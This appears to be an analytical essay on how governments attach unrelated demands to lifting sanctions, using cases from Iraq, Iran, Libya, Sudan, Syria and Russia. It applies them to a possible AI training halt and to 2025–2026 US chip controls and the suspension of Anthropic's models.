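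The United States reportedly offered to remove the listing if Iran promised to reduce tensions in the region and to take no further revenge for the American killing of the Guards' general Qassem Soleimani in 2020. A State Department spokesman said that the United States would negotiate on matters outside the deal only "in good faith with reciprocity". In effect, Washington asked for one unrelated concession in exchange for another. This avoided giving Iran more in return for the nuclear deal itself, but it added a second difficult negotiation. Iran rejected the offer and made one of its own.

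The concession was politically difficult in the United States. Senator Chris Murphy called it "political malpractice" to let the listing prevent a deal, while Senator Ben Cardin, another Democrat, thought it should stay. In August the State Department announced that Iran had dropped the demand, according to The Express Tribune's *US says Iran has dropped demand to remove IRGC terror designation* (2022). There was still no deal, and the E3 later wrote that Iran had refused proposals in March and August 2022 while raising "unacceptable demands beyond the scope of the JCPoA".

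Iran also wanted a guarantee that no future president would leave the agreement. This was the most relevant of its extra demands, because sanctions relief was worth much less if the next administration could cancel it. Biden could not give that guarantee because he had no constitutional means of binding his successors.

### Three conditions for a delay

By the summer of 2025 the UN sanctions had been lifted for more than nine years, but the E3 could still bring them back. Under resolution 2231, which had endorsed the deal, a complaint from any one of them would restore the sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. That power was due to expire on October 18. In July the three governments offered to postpone the expiry if Iran met certain conditions. On August 28 they began the 30-day process but left the offer open.

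The E3's conditions were that Iran resume negotiations, comply with its obligations to inspectors, and address concerns about its highly enriched uranium. They repeated these conditions at the UN the next day (E3, 2025). *UK, France and Germany urge Iran to agree deal* (Nichols, 2025) reported that they would wait up to six months in exchange. The Express Tribune reported that Iran's UN ambassador called the preconditions "unrealistic".

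The conditions on inspectors and uranium were plainly related to the danger. E3's *Iran nuclear* (2025), a letter from the foreign ministers to the UN, reports that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of unaccounted-for uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, and Iran had then stopped cooperating with inspectors. It let some return in late August, but only to its working power station at Bushehr.

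The demand for talks is more debatable. It had a nuclear purpose, since the E3 wanted Iran to negotiate with the United States about an agreement to replace the 2015 deal. But Iran could not meet the demand alone, because talks also depended on the United States, which had just bombed it. The E3 also complained that Iran had not returned to talks aimed at an "acceptable" outcome, which left the E3 to judge what was acceptable. Even so, six months of negotiation was a modest request, clearly connected to the danger. A comparable demand would be a state refusing to raise an AI training cap until its rival agrees to discuss inspections.

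France, one member of the group, had made an openly unrelated demand. On July 3 its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that any decision on sanctions would be "conditional on resolving" the detention of two French citizens, Cécile Kohler and Jacques Paris. He had always told Iran so, according to The Times of Israel's *France says decision on Iran sanctions hinges on release*. Freeing them was a humane aim, but it would not have helped account for Iran's uranium. The three joint conditions do not mention the detainees. Britain and Germany may have kept them off the list, or France may have preferred to pursue the matter separately. A group that has to agree on its conditions can sometimes filter out what only one member wants, though it is a guess that this happened here.

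Russia and China proposed a six-month extension without such conditions. It did not prevail, and the UN sanctions returned in late September.

### War and the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Iran went to war in early 2026. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. The talks since then have linked sanctions relief to shipping, frozen funds and the war.

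Negotiators first tried to take the issues in sequence. The Week's *Iran, US on the brink of peace deal but hurdles remain* (2026) describes a plan in which a 60-day ceasefire would begin with the reopening of the strait and an end to the naval blockade. Harder talks on the nuclear programme, regional security and sanctions would follow. The two governments reached an understanding in mid-June, and on June 22 the United States waived oil sanctions for 60 days, according to Gulf Times' *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Iran, US Conclude Technical Talks; Four Working Groups to Be Formed* (2026) reports that the two governments then agreed to set up separate working groups on sanctions, nuclear issues, economic development and implementation.

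The plan did not hold, and the understanding collapsed in July. By July 1 the negotiators had made no progress on nuclear matters and were back to discussing shipping and financial incentives. The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) noted that they had supposedly settled these issues two weeks before. Iran also planned to charge ships for passage once a toll-free period ended in mid-August. Both sides had made their early concessions temporary, so each could threaten to take them back, much as the Council had planned to do with its 120-day suspensions for Iraq.

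By August, Iran was demanding relief from the blockade as part of any arrangement for the strait, according to Ben Ari (2026) in *Iran demands US blockade relief for Hormuz deal, considers European mine-clearing*. In late September, the United States and Iran met in New York to discuss another phased deal, which might also give Iran access to frozen assets. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) reported that neither wanted to give up its leverage first. In early November, Vice President JD Vance said a deal was still possible. Iran maintained that nuclear talks could begin only after Washington accepted its conditions, including an end to the blockade, according to EconoTimes' *Vance Says Iran Deal Remains Possible as Hormuz Shipping Is Disrupted*.

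Trading an open strait for an end to the blockade is a related demand in the sense used here, because each government is asking the other to stop a wartime measure that is hurting it. Demanding an open strait in exchange for relief from the nuclear sanctions is unrelated, because free passage for tankers would not reduce the danger of an Iranian bomb. The Jerusalem Post's *US offers Iran sanctions relief in exchange for opening Hormuz, halting attacks* described an American offer to make that trade if Iran's allies also stopped their attacks. But in the same newspaper's *Donald Trump willing to bend on Iran sanctions if progress made*, an American official insisted that there would be no deal unless it addressed nuclear issues. A government at war may reasonably decide that the strait is more urgent, but if it uses sanctions relief to open the strait, it will have less to offer for the uranium.

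A deal between Washington and Tehran would not by itself end the UN sanctions. Barrot said in June that France, as a permanent member of the Council, would have to approve lifting them and would do so only if the final terms satisfied it. Emirates 24/7's *No UN sanctions lifting on Iran without French approval* reported that he also wanted the talks to cover Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, two of the subjects on Pompeo's list. France had helped negotiate the 2015 deal, which covered neither, so its support for a wider deal now is some evidence that the old complaint about the 2015 deal's narrow scope was more than a pretext. But the United States had also left the Europeans out of the talks, and they wanted to rejoin. The reverse veto gave France a way to press for both a wider deal and a European role in the talks.

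## Other sanctions whose end was traded, and how common this is

The sanctions disputes over Iraq and Iran were among the most bitter of recent decades, so they may be a poor guide to how sanctions usually end. Governments also asked for something extra while deciding whether to end measures against Libya, Sudan, Syria, Russia and Yugoslavia. In most of these cases, the United States was deciding whether to end its own measures. Libya is the closest parallel to an AI halt because one member of a council threatened to keep a shared measure in force when others were ready to end it.

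### More money from Libya

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 for not cooperating with investigations into the bombing of two airliners. The bomb on Pan Am flight 103 killed 270 people over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, and the one on the French airline UTA's flight 772 killed 170 over Niger the next year. The Council suspended the sanctions in 1999. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each Lockerbie victim, about $2.7 billion in all, and the Council prepared to end the sanctions for good.

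France had settled the UTA case years earlier for $34 million, or $200,000 per victim, a fiftieth of what the Lockerbie families stood to receive. By August 16, American officials were complaining that France would veto the resolution unless Libya paid more, according to Arab News' *Paris Threatens to Veto Lockerbie Deal* (2003). They called the French position hypocritical because France had accepted the smaller sum and, as they pointed out in Dawn's *Row over Libya sanctions*, had even pressed for a quick end to the sanctions.

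The Council met on September 9 with more than 50 Lockerbie relatives in the gallery. The French ambassador asked for more time and said France would otherwise have to block the vote. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that a foundation headed by Muammar Gaddafi's son had promised each UTA family a "humanitarian donation" but had not named the amount. The Council postponed the vote to September 12, when it ended the sanctions. France's threat therefore delayed the end of the sanctions by about four weeks at most.

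France had a real grievance, since Libya was paying very different sums for two similar crimes. The Council's own resolutions also covered compensation. But a larger payment to the UTA families would not have made Libya less likely to bomb another airliner. In Oye's terms, holding out for that payment looks like extortion, because France wanted the sanctions to end anyway.

France made a credible threat, although a government in that position should find it hard to do so. It managed this because a short delay hurt others much more than it hurt France. The sanctions were already suspended, so French companies lost little by waiting, while American officials feared the dispute would undermine the Lockerbie settlement.

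### Sudan, Syria and relations with Israel

The United States put Sudan on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in the 1990s, when the country briefly hosted Osama bin Laden. A president can remove a country from the list by certifying that its government has not supported terrorism for six months and has promised not to in future. Sudan had to do more. *United States Rescinds Designation of Sudan as State Sponsor of Terrorism*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes two steps that opened the way. Sudan agreed to pay $335 million to American victims of terrorism, mostly for al-Qaeda's bombings of two embassies in 1998, and on October 23, 2020, it announced that it would normalise relations with Israel. President Trump certified Sudan's removal three days later. It took effect on December 14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. removes Sudan from list of terrorism sponsors*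 (2020).

The payment concerned terrorism, though only past terrorism, while recognising Israel had little bearing on whether Sudan would support terrorists again. The Media Line's *Pay to Play* reported that Sudan's government insisted the two matters were separate. The Forward's *Trump rescinds Sudan’s terrorist status* reported that the government also wanted to be off the list before it normalised relations, which would be a sensible precaution if it suspected that one was being traded for the other.

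The two governments handled the money more carefully. Sudan paid it into an escrow account, where a third party holds funds until both sides have done their part. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sudan’s Removal from the State Sponsors of Terrorism List*, Sudan could take the money back if Congress did not restore Sudan's immunity from terrorism lawsuits within a year. Some Democrats in Congress also threatened to block the removal until Sudan had settled with the families of people killed on September 11, 2001.

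Sudan's new government took power in August 2019, after the fall of the dictator Omar al-Bashir. Six months of good conduct and the 45-day notice to Congress would have ended in about April 2020. Sudan waited roughly eight months longer, though some of this was probably ordinary delay.

Syria received most of its relief before it had done what Washington asked. Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and on May 13, 2025, Trump announced that he would lift all American sanctions. He said the Saudi crown prince and the Turkish president had asked him to, OPB (2025) reported. The next day he met Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and urged him to join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states had recognised Israel. That request comes first in the official account reproduced by the American Presidency Project (2025). The EUAA, the EU's asylum agency, lists four others:

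- expel foreign terrorists;
- deport Palestinian terrorists;
- help prevent a return of the Islamic State;
- take over the prisons that held its fighters.

Fortune (2025) described a stricter plan that the State Department had drawn up. The plan divided sanctions relief into phases, and to reach the third, Syria would have to join the Abraham Accords and prove that it had destroyed Assad's chemical weapons. It thus gave an unrelated demand the same standing as one that concerned a real danger. On June 30, Trump signed an order ending the main sanctions programme without waiting for Syria to meet either demand.

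Removing the rest still took more than a year. *Takeaways for Iran a Year After the Syria Sanctions Rollback* (Alpert, McCleskey and Maxwell, 2026) reports that Congress repealed the harshest sanctions law in December 2025 and that the administration announced only in July 2026 that it would take Syria off the terrorism list. The paper describes a slow process of waivers, statutes and cautious banks, not a dispute over Israel. The administration may have kept the terrorism listing partly as leverage, since Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said in May 2025 that relief must be followed by "prompt action" on American priorities. But if the delay was mostly procedural, as the paper suggests, ending sanctions can take over eighteen months even when nobody is withholding relief to get something in return.

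### A trade law that outlived its purpose

The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade relations to communist countries that restricted emigration. Congress passed it to pressure the Soviet Union, which was taxing educated Jews who wanted to leave. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia let people leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties* dates the US finding of full compliance to September 1994. But Russia stayed under the law for another eighteen years because only Congress could release it.

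Members of Congress had various reasons not to lift the restrictions on Russia. The Bush administration made half-hearted attempts at repeal in 2002 and 2003, and Brookings attributes their failure partly to a Russian ban on imported chicken, which had nothing to do with emigration. Congress had meanwhile lifted the restrictions on other countries, ten by 2012 according to the Heritage Foundation's *After WTO Membership*.

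Few people were in a hurry to repeal the law, since Russia already received normal tariffs subject to regular reviews. But after Russia joined the World Trade Organization in August 2012, American exporters were at a disadvantage there until Congress repealed the law, so legislators could ask for something else in return. Many wanted sanctions on Russian officials connected with the death in custody of Sergei Magnitsky, an anti-corruption lawyer. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that the Senate Finance Committee had added the Magnitsky bill to the trade legislation in July. The advocacy group Human Rights First wrote in August that disagreement over the bill's details was the main thing holding up repeal. President Obama signed the combined law on December 14, 2012.

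Russia made no concession in exchange for the repeal, which came with new sanctions that Russia opposed. The trade was between American politicians who wanted open markets and others who wanted to punish abuses. If ending an AI halt required a legislature's approval, a government could likewise face demands from its own legislators, even if every foreign government had already agreed to end the halt.

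### Endings without an added price

The UN sanctions on Yugoslavia ended on their stated terms. The Security Council imposed them over the war in Bosnia, suspended them after the Dayton peace agreement of November 1995, and committed to ending them once Bosnia had held free elections. Bosnia voted in September 1996, and the sanctions ended at the start of October.

Human Rights Watch complained in 1997 that Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, had largely been rewarded even though he persecuted minorities and had not handed over indicted war criminals, as the Dayton peace agreement required him to do.

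The United States kept some leverage through its own "outer wall" of measures. It withheld full diplomatic relations and opposed Yugoslav membership of bodies such as the World Bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Sanctions and the Former Yugoslavia* gives the conditions for lifting these measures as further cooperation with the war crimes tribunal and progress on Kosovo, a Serbian province with an Albanian majority. The measures were still in force in October 2000, four years after the UN sanctions ended, according to the International Crisis Group's *Current Sanctions Against Yugoslavia* (2000).

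Cooperation with the tribunal was already part of the Dayton bargain. The United States had added the demand about Kosovo, but it was hardly unrelated, because the original sanctions were meant to stop a Balkan war and another broke out in Kosovo in 1998.

The African Union suspends a member after a coup and readmits it when constitutional government returns. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2019), a survey of how sanctions end, gives Mauritania, Guinea and Niger as examples, none of which stayed under these measures for much more than two years. It mentions no extra demands in any of the three cases. One likely reason is that everyone can see whether soldiers have handed power to civilians. It would be much harder to see whether researchers had learned to control advanced AI.

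### What researchers have counted

The largest study of these endings comes from GIGA, a German research institute. Attia and Grauvogel began with 292 cases of sanctions by the United States, the EU, the UN and regional organisations. Most dated from 1990 to 2015. About 85 per cent had ended by 2018, but fewer than half ended with even partial compliance by the target. American sanctions lasted eight years on average, UN sanctions seven, EU sanctions six and those of regional organisations five.

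The team later expanded the collection to 399 cases up to 2018 (Attia and Grauvogel 2021, *International Sanctions Termination Dataset*). According to GIGA's project summary, *The Termination of International Sanctions*, just over 74 per cent of sanctions were lifted and under a third ended with complete compliance.

These percentages depend a good deal on what counts as a case. In 2003 the United States imposed sanctions on more than 35 countries that would not exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court, and in 2009 Obama lifted such sanctions from 44 countries that had still not agreed. The 2003 group alone is nearly a quarter of the 150 American cases in the original collection. Counting each country separately therefore turns one dispute into many cases in which sanctions ended and the sender got nothing.

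Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020), in *The termination of international sanctions*, asked what makes sanctions end in one way rather than another. They used a competing-risks model, which estimates what raises the chance of each possible ending, in this case the target complying or the sender giving up. A target was more likely to comply if its economy was weak and its politics were unstable. A sender was more likely to give up if it was politically aligned with the target or had changed its own leader.

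When a sender of sanctions drops its original demand because it has received something else, the outcome is not clearly compliance by the target or surrender by the sender. In February 2016, for example, the EU removed 170 people, including President Alexander Lukashenko, from its Belarus sanctions list, although repression continued. Hudáková, Biersteker and Moret (2021), in *Sanctions Relaxation and Conflict Resolution*, explain that Belarus had released six political prisoners, but that the EU was also rewarding it for hosting peace talks about Ukraine. A researcher could call this partial compliance or partial surrender, but both descriptions would leave out the peace talks.

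Hudáková and colleagues reasonably treat the sanctions on Libya as a success, because Libya met the Council's demands about terrorism. A dataset that recorded the case as compliance would be correct but would omit France's demand for more money.

The 2021 dataset records the sender's goals, the outcome and any stated requirements for lifting sanctions, so a researcher could use it to look for cases where the requirements grew. Its published description does not list added demands among its measures. The dataset also relies mainly on official documents, which would seldom mention a favour one government requested in private.

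A codebook for UN sanctions from the Graduate Institute in Geneva (2019) comes closer, because it divides each set of sanctions into episodes and a change of purpose can begin a new one. But a new episode generally requires a new Council resolution. Albright's speech about Saddam Hussein and France's veto threat over Libya would not qualify, since each was a government's statement about how it would use its vote.

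*From Imposition to Lifting*, by Kwon, Nagengast, Yoon and Yotov (2026), estimates that sanctions reduce trade between the countries involved by 58 per cent, and tracks trade after sanctions end. This gives some idea of how much relief is worth to a target, and so how much a blocker might hope to demand for it, but it doesn't show what any blocker has demanded.

### Frequency, delay and price

Nobody appears to have measured how often governments add demands before they end sanctions. Hudáková and colleagues chose eleven cases to illustrate ways of easing sanctions, not disputes over extra demands, so their sample offers a rough indication. In at least four cases (Iraq, Iran, Libya and Yugoslavia), a government with some power over the sanctions asked for more than the original terms. The eleven were prominent and difficult cases, so the share is probably lower among all 399, many of which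 were short, regional and obscure.

The delays and prices in this section's five cases vary too much for an average to mean anything.

| Measure | Extra demand | Was it met? | Delay beyond the stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on Libya | More compensation for UTA families | Libya promised a payment | Up to 4 weeks |
| US terrorism listing of Sudan | $335 million and ties with Israel | Yes, though ties were only announced | Up to about 8 months |
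| US "outer wall" against Yugoslavia | Progress on Kosovo | Not to Washington's satisfaction by October 2000 | At least 4 years |
| Jackson-Vanik law on Russia | Sanctions over Magnitsky's death | Yes, by Congress | 18 years, mostly before the demand existed |
| US sanctions on Syria | Ties with Israel, among other requests | Not before the main relief | None clearly due to the requests |

The delays were short for Libya and Sudan. Both could satisfy most of what the other side wanted with money or a signature, and both badly wanted to end their isolation. Yugoslavia would have had to change its policy in a province it regarded as its own. In the Russian case, until 2012 hardly anyone lost enough from waiting to force a decision. This fits the bargaining models, in which the side that suffers more from delay makes the larger concession, though five cases could fit many theories.

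Only Sudan's price is known precisely, but it is unclear how much of the money was for the delisting. Sudan also wanted protection from lawsuits by the same victims, and it might have paid for that alone.

These cases are known because somebody made a demand in public or complained about one. If a government asked for a favour privately and got it quickly, the sanctions would seem to have ended on their stated terms. Trades could therefore be more common than the record suggests, and the typical delay could be shorter.

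France could still fly its airliners and sell its goods while Libya waited for sanctions to end, but a state that blocked the end of an AI halt would also be restraining its own companies. How often states make such demands in sanctions disputes is therefore an uncertain guide to how often they would make them during a halt.

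## Bargaining over AI restrictions in 2025 and 2026

Governments have also bargained over restrictions on AI itself. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its most capable models. Neither measure was an international halt on training. Washington imposed both alone and could lift them without other countries' consent, so no foreign government had a reverse veto. But in each case someone badly wanted the restriction gone, and the American government got something when it lifted the restriction.

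### Chips for magnets

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be weak enough to sell in China under the American rules of the time. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it anyway, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia had no other ready market for the chips and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The same month, China responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export several rare earth metals and the powerful magnets made from them, and American carmakers soon ran short of them.

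In July the administration reversed itself and told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks with China, also said that the United States had used the H20 restriction in negotiations. A month earlier he had told senators that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths.

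By Lutnick's account, the United States lifted an AI restriction in return for magnets, which were unrelated to the danger it had cited, the chips' use in supercomputers. But officials also argued that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, a reason that does concern the danger, whether or not it is correct. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for the reversal and met Trump a few days before it. Even if the administration gave way for one of these reasons, it would still have liked to present the decision as part of a bargain. Lutnick's remark is therefore good evidence that officials linked the two issues, but weaker evidence that the magnets were the reason for the reversal.

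The administration then asked Nvidia for money. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips they sold in China. Trump said he had first asked Huang for 20 per cent. In December he allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25 per cent share. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* lists these sales among several ways Trump has weakened policies meant to slow China's technological progress.

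The payment is harder to defend than the exchange for magnets, which met a different security need. If an H20 is dangerous in a Chinese supercomputer, giving the Treasury a share of the revenue does not make it less dangerous. Nvidia was in much the same position as the landowners in the American building-permit cases. It had already made a product for the Chinese market, needed an official's permission to sell it there, and was better off with 85 per cent of the revenue than with none.

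### What the truce delivered

In the autumn of 2025 Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea and agreed to a wider truce. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China committed in a single agreement to effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths, end its retaliation against American chip makers, and stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

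Between November 2025 and September 2026, however, the United States imported an average of only 19.3 tonnes a month of the affected rare-earth compounds and metals from China, compared with 76.8 tonnes before the restrictions of April 2025. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) cites these figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Some buyers may have found other suppliers, but a fall of three quarters makes it doubtful that China gave up its controls in practice. A government that lifts a restriction in exchange for a promise may have trouble getting the promise kept.

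China also kept its concessions temporary. In December 2024 it had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for tighter chip controls under President Biden. It suspended that ban for a year as part of the truce. On November 24, 2026, it extended the suspension only until January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reported that China had also given 11 American companies and organisations two more months of relief from a trade blacklist. Like the 120-day suspensions planned for Iraq, this relief ends unless China renews it.

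### Chip controls at the end of 2026

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies renting American computing power abroad. Foreign data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries face extra licensing because the department thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites a pre-rule estimate that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

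Some officials may have held back restrictions to protect relations with China. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing and said he understood both sides of the disagreement, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If he was right about Lutnick, the trade truce affected when a security measure began as well as when one ended.

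Advocates of a tougher line feared that Trump would reverse the new rule or bargain with it when he met Xi that week, according to a New York Times report relayed by IANS. IANS noted that these fears did not show that he intended to do so. He did not announce a reversal. After the meeting, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". He also said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

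In the earlier model, the less A gains from having the restriction lifted, the less it gives B. Likewise, if China could make its own chips, it would offer little for permission to buy American ones. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States will keep this leverage for some time.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 12, 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models.

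The government said it was worried that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards against harmful use. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) links this to a wider concern in the administration that military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia might misuse advanced AI. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

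Outsiders could not easily judge between these accounts. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons or legal basis. The most likely legal basis was a 2018 law under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often used this power to block chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Just Security urged the department to publish the threat and the steps that would remove it. Those steps would have served as relaxation conditions with which people could compare the final terms.

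The government lifted the order in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and on June 30 it withdrew the remaining restrictions. Fable came back the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

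In a letter to Anthropic, Lutnick wrote that the government had lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic's announcement went further than the letter, and it is unclear how much of what it added the government had demanded.

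| Commitment | Where it appears | Related to the danger of misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Find and address security risks | Lutnick's letter | Yes |
| Report malicious activity | Lutnick's letter | Yes |
| Cooperate on protocols for Fable and Mythos | Lutnick's letter | Yes |
| Cooperate on protocols for future models | Lutnick's letter | Yes, but not needed to make Fable or Mythos safe |
| Let the government test new models before release | Anthropic's announcement | Yes, but not needed to make Fable or Mythos safe |
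| Develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Anthropic's announcement | Yes |
| Assign research teams to keep models in line with government priorities | Anthropic's announcement | Depends on the priorities |

None of these resembles a share of revenue. The commitments on future models are the most interesting, because a protocol for a model that does not yet exist cannot make Fable harder to jailbreak. The government could fairly answer that the next model will probably be more capable and have the same weaknesses, and that repeating the whole dispute each time would be foolish. But Trump had signed an executive order that month under which developers could choose to show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Anthropic now had less of a choice, because Lutnick's terms would let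 him take Fable away again if the company broke its word about a future model.

The promise about government priorities is the vaguest. It would relate to jailbreaks if it meant preventing cyberattacks, but not if it came to cover what the models may say about politics or which military work they will do. There is no sign that either side read it that broadly in June.

### Was the June order political leverage?

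Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic's models to punish the company for an earlier dispute. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove adds that, according to Politico, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weaknesses, the government was also failing the test that Thailand had failed over cigarettes, because it applied its stated reason only to Anthropic's models.

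The government's treatment of OpenAI weakens this suspicion. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process was not "optimal". The administration therefore seems to have been worried about more than one developer, and to have issued an order to the one that turned down a request. That could still reflect a grudge, but it could also reflect a sincere belief that the danger was real.

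The reported terms also contain nothing about surveillance or autonomous weapons. If the government had wanted to use the order to win the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it could have asked for concessions on these subjects when the terms were negotiated. It may have asked in private and been refused, but the dispute did not end in June. Anthropic was still challenging the supply-chain designation in court in October, according to The Next Web.

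Some members of the European Parliament or national legislatures in Europe made a different complaint. They called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. They objected to the power itself, which would worry them even if the Americans had used it honestly in this case.

Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse. It had recently filed to sell shares to the public, with a private valuation of $965 billion, and Bove thought that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the sale. Each week that Fable stayed off, Anthropic lost much more than the government did. Anthropic made nearly all of the concessions, as the bargaining models would predict. There is fairly strong evidence that the government used the end of the restriction to gain more influence over future releases, but only weak evidence that it did so to retaliate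 over an unrelated dispute.

### AI at the trade talks

The United States and China have discussed AI safety mostly through their tariff negotiators. On September 20, 2026, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic and trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams also discussed AI. Bessent used these meetings to work on a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

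Trump and Xi approved the channel in Washington a few days later. They also created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. The leaders also agreed to keep working through a Board of Trade. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

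On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the next summit to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of them. In the same speech, which ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reproduces from Reuters, he discussed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American crops.

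Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Neither side announced a trade agreement. The leaders left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce, which expires on January 10, to a meeting in Miami in mid-December.

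### Beijing and the proposals for a slower pace

Neither summit limited training, and neither government has shown much interest in American companies' 2026 proposals to slow AI development. In September Amodei published an essay on AI's promise and dangers that also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian states. On September 14 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) interprets his statement to mean that Beijing wants an equal part in setting the standards.

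Guo did not say what China wanted in return for cooperating. He objected only to how Amodei had framed the problem, and a government holding out for tariff cuts would presumably have hinted at them. Xi had called for shared rules on AI in July. Trump, by contrast, told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the end of 2026, neither government has proposed a halt, which is a more basic obstacle to one than any demands over lifting it.

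### Does a shared table mean linkage?

Having the same officials negotiate AI safety and tariffs makes it easy to trade one for the other. Bessent can offer He Lifeng a concession on both subjects in one afternoon, without consulting another department's negotiators. Xi also raised trade, AI and Taiwan in one conversation. But leaders usually cover several subjects when they talk, and none of the reports describes either side making AI safety depend on a concession on another subject.

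Some evidence suggests that the United States and China kept AI and trade apart. The Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods", and CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* concluded that this seemed to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls outside the board's talks. Bessent said that the two countries' understanding on military AI would survive their competition.

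Unlike safety, chip controls are part of the trade bargain, at least for Beijing, whether or not the Board of Trade discusses them. China's Commerce Ministry said the November rule on rented computing power violated the understandings between Trump and Xi, meaning the trade truce, and threatened countermeasures.

Washington issued that rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which provides a rough test of whether Beijing wanted to use AI safety as leverage. Beijing could have cancelled the dialogue or refused to discuss human control until Washington withdrew the rule. Instead Xi asked for more coordination on safety, and five days later China extended its pause on the minerals ban. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was keeping the AI dispute from affecting the truce, while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case of further chip controls.

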